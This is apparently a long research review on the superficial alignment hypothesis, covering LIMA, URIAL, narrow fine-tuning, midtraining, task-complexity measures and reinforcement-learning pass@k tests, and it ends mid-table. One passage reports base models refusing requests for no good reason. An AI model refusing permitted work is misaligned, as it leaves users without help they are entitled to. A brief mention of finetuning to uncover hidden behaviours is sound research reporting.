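An invented example shows how a model can rank answers correctly and still fail to give one. Suppose a base model can continue the tiramisu request in only three ways, with the probabilities in the second column. Training on answers alone makes each answer 100 times as likely relative to the continuation that isn't an answer. The last column shows the results, rescaled to add up to one.

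| Continuation | Before training | Weight after training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another request, for a cake recipe | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| A tiramisu recipe | 0.03 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Advice on writing a cover letter | 0.01 | 1 | 0.20 |

The recipe ends up more likely than the advice because the base model already gave it three times the probability, not because the training favoured it. Real training changes different answers by different amounts, but the same mechanism could explain why leaving out the requests did so little harm.

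### Poems, chess games and three rules

The answers-only model was still trained on good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on a single narrow task, so that most of the training answers would be useless as replies to ordinary requests. In one dataset, every request was for a poem with a given title, and the answer was the poem. The table shows the models' win rates against a model trained normally on LIMA's data.

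| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMA's answers, without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |

The model fine-tuned on poems answered in prose when asked how the US states got their names. The one fine-tuned on mathematics also gave a sensible reply, though models trained on this data tended to end their answers with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in the data does. The more a request resembled the mathematics problems, the more the answer resembled their solutions. Requests unlike anything in the fine-tuning data mostly got ordinary answers, which the model can only have learned to give in pretraining.

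The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all the games begin with one of a few moves, so the model learned to give those openings a very high probability. Training on a narrow task can therefore fail to bring out general ability, depending on the task.

For their last experiment, they did not train the model at all. They wrote three rules by hand and multiplied the base model's token probabilities by those from the rules:

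- The longer the answer gets, the more likely it is to end.
- Fifteen tokens become more or less likely throughout. For example, "I" and "should" become less likely because the base model often used them to refuse requests for no good reason.
- A token that has already appeared becomes less likely to appear again.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B beat the model trained on LIMA 24.4% of the time, slightly more often than it did after training on any of the narrow tasks. Leaving out any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The rules contain no information about recipes, history or any other subject, so all the content came from the base model.

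This is probably the most direct evidence that a base model needs only a small change to follow instructions. But a win rate of 24.4% is well below 50%, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that only one of the three sample answers they print is really good. The comparison was with a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples, so while the experiment explains how a model starts to answer requests, it doesn't show that three rules could replace the much longer post-training of a commercial assistant.

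### Can a base model imitate its tuned version?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked at individual answers instead of average quality. They argue that a model can reasonably be said to have an ability if a prompt can consistently bring it out. They therefore tried to prompt the 7-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to write the same answers as the tuned versions.

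They sampled five answers from the prompted base model, found the one closest to the tuned model's answer, and measured the overlap in vocabulary on a scale from 0 to 1. The tuned model's wording also varies each time it answers, so they used the overlap between its own answers as the target. With the best prompts, Llama 2's base version reached 0.33 against a target of 0.34 on open-ended questions such as requests for advice. On controversial questions, it reached 0.31 against a target of 0.36.

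However, the best prompts contained GPT-4's summary of the tuned model's answer that the base model was supposed to imitate. The experiment shows that the base model can expand a summary into an answer in the right style, but the summary may have supplied some of the ideas. Including the tuned model's answers to other questions in the prompt also brought the base model closer to the tuned model, though not as close.

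Lake and colleagues also offer a more favourable interpretation of the loss of variety in post-training. They found that the tuned Llama 2 often combined points from several of the base model's answers into one longer answer, and that the material it left out was mostly unhelpful. On controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the tuned model more often presented both sides. If this interpretation is right, part of the measured loss comes from putting the same information into fewer, fuller answers. It's less clear that this applies to creative writing, where different stories can't be combined into one answer in the same way.

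### Ninety tuned models

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) trained 90 models, many of them on data like FLAN's, starting from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They then statistically compared each tuned model's scores on prompts without examples with its base model's scores on prompts with examples.

The two sets of scores were significantly correlated. Both base and tuned models also did worse when the researchers translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic or replaced meaningful labels such as "Premise" with "Input 1". Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning doesn't give a model fundamentally new abilities, and that its pretraining data limits the tasks it can solve.

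A correlation between the scores of base and tuned models can't establish such a limit. The measure used, Spearman's rank correlation, compares only the order of the scores. If a base model scores 20, 40 and 60 on three tasks and its tuned version scores 50, 70 and 90, the correlation is perfect, even though tuning has added 30 points to every score. Some tasks are also harder than others, so even two unrelated models would tend to do well on the same ones.

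Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that on a few BIG-Bench tasks unlike the tuning data, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models couldn't solve with examples. This is more direct evidence of a limit on what tuning can add, but it covers only those tasks, models with up to 13 billion parameters, and tuning mostly on academic datasets. It provides little evidence about training a model for longer, or on data chosen to teach the missing skill.

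### Where prompting falls short

Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use for research. They compared each prompted base model with its developer's tuned version on MT-Bench's opening and follow-up questions.

| Model | URIAL, opening question | Tuned, opening question | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
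| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat tuning on the opening question for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, and Lin and colleagues had used both in their own tests. Newer tuned models scored well above URIAL. GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with URIAL and 8.99 after tuning, and about four-fifths of that gap came from the follow-up questions.

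Part of the problem is that URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added them, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. A few more two-part examples raised it to 6.71, still a point below the tuned version's score. Adding up to several hundred single-question examples didn't close the gap either, because the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30.

In another comparison, prompting and fine-tuning used the same examples, as few as 3 and as many as 4,000. When the examples were good, the two methods did about equally well on the first question in a conversation, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. The prompted models did even worse on follow-ups than base models with no examples, which suggests that they copied the pattern of the examples too closely.

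These results show that URIAL can't replace post-training, but they don't disprove the hypothesis, since a better prompt might have brought out more of the model's abilities. The developers' tuned versions had also been trained on much more data than the few examples that LIMA or URIAL used, and a benchmark score can't show how much of that training taught new skills.

### Sampling settings

Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from always choosing the most likely token and penalising repetition, settings that Lin and colleagues had barely discussed. With these settings but no examples, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the opening questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, but with URIAL it dropped noticeably only at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, which allows very unlikely tokens.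 The tuned version did about equally well at every setting.

This result suggests that URIAL's three examples helped less than they first seemed to. It also strengthens the case that the ability was already in the base model, which had neither post-training nor examples to help it in this test. The repetition penalty is similar to one of Hewitt and colleagues' three rules.

Tuning does appear to add reliability. A base model may give its highest probability to a reasonable answer while leaving a lot of probability on bad tokens, and random sampling will sometimes pick one of them. A single bad token early in an answer can send the rest in the wrong direction. Tuning moves probability away from these tokens, so a good answer no longer depends on carefully chosen sampling settings. Users would notice a large improvement even if the model had learned nothing new.

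### Instructions already in the pretraining data

The base model's pretraining data may already include instructions with answers, although all these experiments treat the model as having learned only to continue text. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also used the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally added such examples. The training experiments gave similar results on both models.

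That makes deliberate instruction data an unlikely explanation for the 2024 results. Questions and answers on ordinary web pages could still have influenced them, but under the hypothesis, such text is part of pretraining.

The check would not work on newer OLMo models. Many developers now add midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses less text, chosen more carefully. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that the data often includes text formatted as instructions. The base models these developers release have usually been through midtraining.

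*OLMo-Detect* reports that the Allen Institute for AI's midtraining mix for OLMo 2 contained 17 billion tokens of FLAN data. *Olmo 3* reports that its developers included such data more intentionally in their 100-billion-token midtraining mix, to prepare the model for post-training.

| Type of data | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 5.0 billion | 5.0% |
| Tülu 3's supervised examples | 1.1 billion | 1.1% |
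| Written-out reasoning, mostly by other models | 8.3 billion | 8.3% |
| Questions and answers generated from web text | 13.9 billion | 13.9% |

The Olmo 3 base model has already been instruction-tuned by 2021 standards. The FLAN data it was trained on contains about 20 times as many tokens as the original FLAN models saw during instruction tuning. Together, the FLAN data and the Tülu 3 examples are about 8,000 times the size of LIMA's dataset.

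Other developers do much the same, although there is no complete count. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model, received early instruction data in the last 12.5% of its pretraining tokens. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes midtraining coding models, including Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5 and Composer 2, on hundreds of billions of tokens, many of them from records of AI agents at work. Outsiders can't tell what a base model was trained on if its developer doesn't publish the data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that possible leaks of benchmark questions into the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models have made many early studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards hard to interpret.

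Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured how much this kind of data affects which abilities a prompt can bring out. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 42% of the MATH-500 problems on the first attempt. When the researchers forced every answer to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", it solved 78%. This opening contains no mathematics and no instruction to reason, so the model must already have been able to solve the extra problems.

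The word "Okay" also opens 83% of the written-out reasoning in the model's midtraining data. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers repeated the midtraining on a 10-billion-token version of that data, with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. This raised the accuracy of answers forced to begin with "Chicken" from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as for answers beginning with "Okay". In a similar experiment, they replaced "step by step" in the data with "duck duck goose". Telling the model to "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as telling it to think step by step.

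The opening "Okay" still worked after Wang, Dravid and colleagues removed it from the midtraining data, and it had improved accuracy even before midtraining, so earlier pretraining must have contributed too. But when they used "Okay" to introduce questions in the data instead, the model responded to it by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. A prompt can therefore fail because the training data links its wording to something else, even when the model has the ability. None of the openings they tried worked well for Llama-3.1-8B, so reasoning may not be as easy to bring out in base models with different training data as it was in Olmo 3.

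## The case that post-training teaches more than style, and how to measure it

The experiments with LIMA and URIAL mostly used open-ended requests, where good style can greatly improve how an answer is judged. Researchers who doubt the superficial alignment hypothesis have tested models on tasks with right answers. If a small set of examples is enough to tune a model, its accuracy on these tasks should also soon stop rising as more examples are added.

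### Gains from more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one kind of task at a time. The tasks were GSM8K's mathematics problems, questions that take two steps to answer, programming, and instructions with constraints. They started with 100 examples and went up to 10,000 where they had that many. Accuracy kept rising and roughly followed a power law:

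$$P=aD^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. The table shows the accuracy that their constants give for mathematics.

| Model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 10% | 15% | 21% | × 1.46 |
| Llama-2 70B | 44% | 61% | 82% | × 1.40 |
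| Llama-3 8B | 34% | 47% | 62% | × 1.37 |
| Llama-3 70B | 53% | 69% | 86% | × 1.29 |

Larger models gained more points from the same data. Increasing the data from 100 examples to 7,500 added about 11 points for the smallest Llama 2 model and 38 for the largest. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that larger models learn better from additional data, but the 70-billion-parameter models gained slightly less in mathematics in proportion to their starting scores. Their power law was steeper than the smaller models' only on instructions with constraints.

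The formula only describes the range tested. For Llama-3 70B it reaches 100% at about 30,000 examples, so it must fail by then. Within the tested range, there is no sign that the models learned a style from the first few examples and then stopped improving. The same pattern appeared on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, so it probably doesn't come from GSM8K test questions in the pretraining data.

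### Chat-style and task-specific examples

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

| | GSM8K | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after LIMA's examples | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy after task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
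| Judge preferred the LIMA-trained model | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge preferred the task-trained model | 0.24% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers on 84.4% of the problems, although that model answered only 14.7% correctly. If the judge saw the same answers that were scored for accuracy, it chose a wrong answer on at least 69.7% of the problems and rejected a correct one on at least 16%. The task-trained model wrote in GSM8K's terse format, with short sub-questions, calculations and a bare number at the end, which probably looked less helpful than a fluent explanation.

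This is a good reason to distrust win rates for mathematics, including the ones that made small training sets look sufficient. It is weaker evidence that the 1,000 mathematics examples taught the model mathematics, because they also showed the model that it should work through problems in steps. The tests gave no worked examples in the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the 46.5% the base model could have reached with a good prompt.

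### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what the extra examples changed, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama-3 8B and 70B after different amounts of training. GPT-4o labelled each answer for format and reasoning errors, and for calculation errors in mathematics. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as examples were added, up to the full training set.

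The researchers also report that the total number of mistakes correlated more strongly with reasoning errors than with format errors. The difference is small in mathematics, with an r² of 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors, and each correlation rests on only four versions of a model. The order in which the two kinds of error declined is more informative, because it contradicts the idea that tuning is finished once the format is right.

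A drop in reasoning errors doesn't show whether the reasoning came from pretraining or post-training, because a base model that already reasons correctly on some attempts would also make fewer errors as training made it more consistent.

### Facts from after pretraining

New facts are a cleaner test, because pretraining can't have covered an event that happened later. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for Llama-3 8B's pretraining data, and wrote two questions about each. For example, Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The direct question asked for the artist, and the two-step question asked for the artist's father.

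They used the base model and a version they had first trained on two-step questions about older facts. Each cell shows the number of correct answers out of 100, first for the direct questions and then for the two-step questions.

| Model | Without the new facts | After training on them | With the relevant fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 / 12 | 65 / 37 | 49 / 34 |
| Trained on two-step questions | 32 / 27 | 81 / 55 | 86 / 71 |

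After training on the facts, the base model answered 65 direct questions correctly, up from 8. The training prompts were these same questions, so the score measures memorisation, but it still shows that post-training can store new facts. This is consistent with LIMA's claim that models learn "almost entirely" in pretraining, which allows for some learning afterwards.

Practice on older facts made the model much better at the two-step questions, which were not in its training data, even when the prompt supplied the new fact. Raghavendra and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training can teach a model to reason with new information. Part of the gain probably came from learning to answer questions, since with the fact in the prompt, a model trained only on LIMA's examples answered 48 of the two-step questions correctly, compared with the base model's 34. The practice data also had the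 model recall the relevant event before answering, which is useful training for this test. The model that practiced on older facts answered 32 questions correctly without the new facts, which suggests that some of those facts were guessable or already in the pretraining data.

However, supervised training does not reliably add knowledge. Both versions still got some events wrong after training on them, the base model more often. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises other studies, which also found that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes it hallucinate more.

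### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from ability by limiting which part of the model could change. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. The output layer, a matrix $W$, then turns $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers froze everything before the output layer and trained only an adjustment to it:

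$$\text{scores}=(W+\Delta W)\,h$$

The adjustment was trained to reproduce the token probabilities of Llama 2's chat version. It can change which token the model picks, but not how the earlier layers process the text. Each cell in the table below gives the result for the 7-billion-parameter model, then for the 13-billion-parameter one.

| Version | GSM8K accuracy | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
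|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% / 6.6% | 34% / 23% | 66% / 80% |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9% / 17.7% | 41% / 50% | 7% / 5% |
| Base model with adjusted output layer | 14.0% / 22.6% | 66% / 55% | 0% / 0% |
| Chat version | 23.0% / 32.4% | 68% / 71% | 0% / 0% |

The adjusted output layer stopped the harmful answers completely, but it recovered only 53% and 62% of the chat versions' gains in mathematics. In one problem, the task was to find the total cost of some pastries. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the adjusted layer, it correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694. Chen, Perin and colleagues conclude that post-training also improves reasoning and the use of context, which an output layer can't supply.

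That conclusion depends on treating the output layer as the boundary between style and ability. A tiny change in a middle layer might bring out a skill the model already has, and this test would count that change as deep. Adjusting the output layer isn't a small change either, since that layer has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B.

Another of their experiments supports the opposite conclusion. They trained a similar adjustment on the smaller model, using that model's most likely tokens as input, then attached the adjustment to the larger base model. The larger model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. The same adjustment had brought the smaller model to only 11.1%, so the difference must have come from the larger model.

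### Lambert's elicitation view

Nathan Lambert, the lead author of *Tülu 3*, agrees that most abilities come from pretraining but rejects the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (March 2025), he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviour in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then gain most of their speed from aerodynamic changes during the year. He cites OLMoE, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two rounds of post-training, while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

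Lambert thinks LIMA's supporters drew the wrong lesson from chat benchmarks. Training on a few thousand examples can greatly raise a model's scores on those benchmarks, but it doesn't always improve harder abilities. When reinforcement learning trains a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, the model scores higher on many reasoning tests, and Lambert doesn't regard that as a change of style.

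The main counterargument he considers is that some supervised datasets keep helping as they grow. In one case, mathematics scores kept rising up to 14.3 million examples. He replies that most of the gain comes early. The power law above also fits this view, since Llama-3 8B reached more than half as much accuracy with the first 100 examples as it did with 7,500.

Lambert accepts that Raghavendra and colleagues showed post-training can teach new skills. But he finds it hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and considers it safer to assume that pretraining already covered it. That is a reasonable assumption for a developer, but it isn't evidence that it did. He also counts midtraining as post-training, while someone who tests a released base model counts it as part of pretraining. The two could therefore disagree about where an ability came from even if they agree on every experimental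 result.

### Learning or slow access

A steadily rising score could come from a new ability or from an existing one becoming more reliable. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because both can start from the same score and improve with more data.

They propose measuring how much useful information the model takes from its training examples. The loss on an answer, expressed in bits, is the length of the shortest code for that answer under the model's predictions. An answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/256 costs 8. Excess description length is

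$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 8 bits per answer and end at 1 bit after 100 examples. One drops to 1 bit after a single example, so it has absorbed about 7 bits. The other improves evenly over all 100 examples and absorbs about 350 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably needed only a hint about what to do. If the training answers are random, nothing carries over to new examples, and the expected number of bits absorbed is zero.

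A single example can be enough to show a model which kind of reply is wanted when it has only a few plausible interpretations to choose from. Donoway and colleagues mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies.

Teaching a skill with many parts should produce a different learning pattern. If a task requires 100 concepts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover them all. The information gained per example can rise as the model approaches full coverage, then fall. Models learn format early and quickly, which complicates the measurement, so the researchers recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

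These are toy models, but *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real ones. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge, a link that accuracy curves alone can't establish.

### Task complexity

Excess description length applies to training, so it can't compare a training set with a prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, uses a broader measure. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

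$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\theta$ is the set of model weights, which the program $P$ can use without adding to its length. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without a model would have to contain all the information it needs about language and arithmetic, but a program that can use a model may need only a prompt. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many tasks that would otherwise require very long programs need only short ones once a pretrained model is available.

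This puts the different kinds of evidence for the hypothesis on one scale. The table shows how, with invented sizes.

| Method | What the program contains | Invented example | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Compressed prompt | 400 tokens at 1 bit each | 400 bits |
| Training data | Compressed examples | 1,000 examples of 200 tokens, at 1 bit per token | 200,000 bits |
| Adapter | Extra weights to add to the frozen model | 1 million weights at 16 bits each | 16 million bits |

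Each program also includes a short Python script, which took about 2,000 to 8,400 bits in the experiments. Standard software libraries count as part of the computer. The model itself compresses the prompt or examples, so text to which it assigns high probability takes few bits to store. A program that includes training data decompresses the data and trains the model each time it runs, which takes time but doesn't add to the program's length.

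### How short the programs were

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They took each model from the end of its first pretraining stage, before the midtraining that adds many instructions to Olmo 3's training data. Before any adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems.

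| Task and model | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Olmo 3 32B | 72.2% | 4,358 bits |
| GSM8K, Olmo 3 32B | 78.4% | About 1.2 million bits |
| English-to-French translation, Olmo 3 7B | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 | 3,992 bits |
| IFEval, all three models | Best score found for each | Just over 10 million bits |

The program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% is 545 bytes (4,360 bits) long, about the length of a short paragraph of plain text. Most of the shortest programs used prompts. If this one did too, its script took up 3,704 bits and left about 650 for the examples. That is far too little to teach arithmetic, so the pretrained model must already have had nearly all of the ability.

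The next six points required a program about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs hardly improved on 78.4%. From this, Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the finding that accuracy keeps rising with more examples. They argue that a task has no single complexity, because higher scores can require much more information. They also tested the output-layer method on Olmo 3 7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. They see no reason to restrict "superficial" to that layer.

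The IFEval result fits the original hypothesis poorly, because it shows that a change of format can take a lot of information to learn. Obeying a word limit seems more a matter of format than solving a mathematics problem, yet Olmo 3 7B needed about 25 million bits for its best IFEval score and 5 million for its best GSM8K score. The model may have to learn each type of constraint separately.

### Before and after post-training

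Vergara-Browne and colleagues then measured the programs again, starting from the developers' post-trained models. With the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, reaching the best scores on the two benchmarks had taken programs of millions of bits. After post-training, lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits barely changed the scores. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

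The program's length excludes the post-trained weights, which now contain information that the program previously had to supply. The drop in length therefore doesn't mean that post-training added only a few thousand bits. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, matching the earlier best score took at most 5 million bits of such information, or about 0.6 megabytes. Its developers' post-training data came to about 180 gigabytes, though most of it was for other tasks.

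Supporters of the hypothesis can therefore say that pretraining had already supplied most of what a model needs for a good score, and that post-training made that score much easier to reach. But this claim is weaker than LIMA's. The new definition doesn't specify how short the program or how high the score must be. It also covers many tasks rather than all of them, so no single failure can refute it.

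Critics can point to the higher best scores. None of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried with the pretrained SmolLM3 came near 82.8%, even though some retrained the whole model on 395,000 mathematics examples. This is the strongest sign in their results that later training did more than improve access, but there are three reasons for caution:

- **Upper bounds:** nobody can compute the true shortest length, so every measured length is an upper bound. A program that works proves that its length is enough. Failing to find one for 82.8% doesn't prove that none exists.
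- **Benchmark training data:** the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. This could explain much of the drop in length. It explains the higher scores less well, because the programs for the pretrained models used similar material.
- **Midtraining:** the pretrained models came from the end of the first stage, so the comparison also includes midtraining. For SmolLM3 that was 3.2 trillion tokens, about 85 times as many as the unique tokens in its post-training data.

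### Updates of a few bytes

Some adaptations are much smaller. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from training all of them, and that recovering 95% takes thousands or tens of thousands. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in Gemma. The model needed 5% of an adapter's weights to show its known tendency to express distress, but at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek.

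Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning. They trained 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and used fixed random matrices to spread their effect across the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. They attribute the gap to the many details in a worked solution that don't matter, which the model can't distinguish from those that do. A reward indicates only whether an answer was right, so the model has much less to store.

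They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. Their results show how much the starting score matters. In a second set of tests with a different setup, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, which leaves little of the 15-point gain to explain. The harder problems in MATH500 are better evidence. Training 13 parameters raised the model's score on them from 64.6% to 74.6%, and training the whole model raised it to 78.2%.

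This model had already been through instruction tuning, and Qwen's pretraining data may have contained similar problems. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same performance. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores, which suggests that existing abilities become easier to bring out as models grow.

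Even a 26-byte update doesn't prove that an ability was there from the start, because these measures reflect how much information the update contains, not how much computation produced it. The rules of chess fit in a few kilobytes, yet DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than those rules and became stronger than the best existing chess programs by playing against itself. Reinforcement learning also lets a model train on its own attempts, so a short training program run for long enough could produce an ability that neither the program nor the original weights contained.

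## Whether reinforcement learning reaches answers the pretrained model could not

Reinforcement learning lets a model go beyond the answers in a dataset, but the model learns only from its own attempts, and if none of them is correct, there is nothing to reward. Researchers disagree about whether training still leads to correct answers that the starting model could not have found even with many attempts.

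Most of the evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, because a program can grade thousands of attempts and researchers can count the problems a model solves at least once. They can't do this for open-ended requests, which have no correct answer.

The numbers below therefore don't apply to human feedback, but the mechanism does, because both kinds of training reweight answers that the policy samples. InstructGPT's training sampled only about eight answers per prompt, so it was less likely to produce rare ones than the training of some of the models described here.

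### Accessible support

Language models hardly ever give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so a zero probability before training is too strict a test of whether training created an ability. Even a model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰ of writing any particular 100-token proof. By this test, that model can already write the proof, and no training could give it a new ability.

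Li and Liu instead consider a model's "accessible support", meaning the behaviours it can produce in practice, given finite limits on sampling, search, optimisation and distance from the starting model. Elicitation makes those behaviours more reliable, and creation brings new ones within reach. They give no threshold, because what is within reach depends on the model, the sampling settings and the budget. The same training run could count as creation with a budget of ten attempts and as elicitation with ten thousand.

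Li and Liu describe four regimes. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Regime | Starting model's chance per attempt | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | 0.5 | Make a common behaviour reliable |
| Tail reweighting | 0.01 | Sample a rare success and reinforce it |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | 10⁻¹⁰ | Keep partial successes long enough to build on them |
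| Unsupported | Effectively 0 | Bring in new data, tools or a different model |

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 90% by making correct answers it already produces occasionally more likely. This looks like a new skill on any benchmark that counts one attempt, even though the model could already solve the problem. Training can also reach solutions that the pretrained model would almost never produce in full. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It would then produce a complete solution about once in 10 billion attempts. If a program can check each step and keep the correct ones, the model needs only about 100 tries per step, or 500 in all. Search, rewards for intermediate steps and feedback from tools can all help in this way.

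On this view, the type of training alone doesn't determine whether a model can reach new answers. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions can help a model reach answers it couldn't before, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting model may only make answers it could already reach more likely.

### The pass@k test

Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning produces new abilities by comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems with probability 0.05 per attempt. After training, it might solve six of them with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solve the other four.

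| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 2 | 10% | 59% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model does far better with a single attempt, but the curves cross at 18 attempts, and beyond that the base model solves more of the problems. Training made the model reliable on six problems but unable to solve four others that it could solve before. If training had added new abilities without removing old ones, the trained model would have stayed ahead at any number of attempts the researchers could run.

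The test gets less reliable as the number of attempts grows, because a model becomes more likely to guess the right answer by chance. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Researchers therefore have to read the reasoning as well, or use tasks such as programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass.

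### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew, usually within tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models had no worked examples in their prompts, so these results may understate what they could do.

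In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 competition problems. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems | 821 new problems from the same source | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
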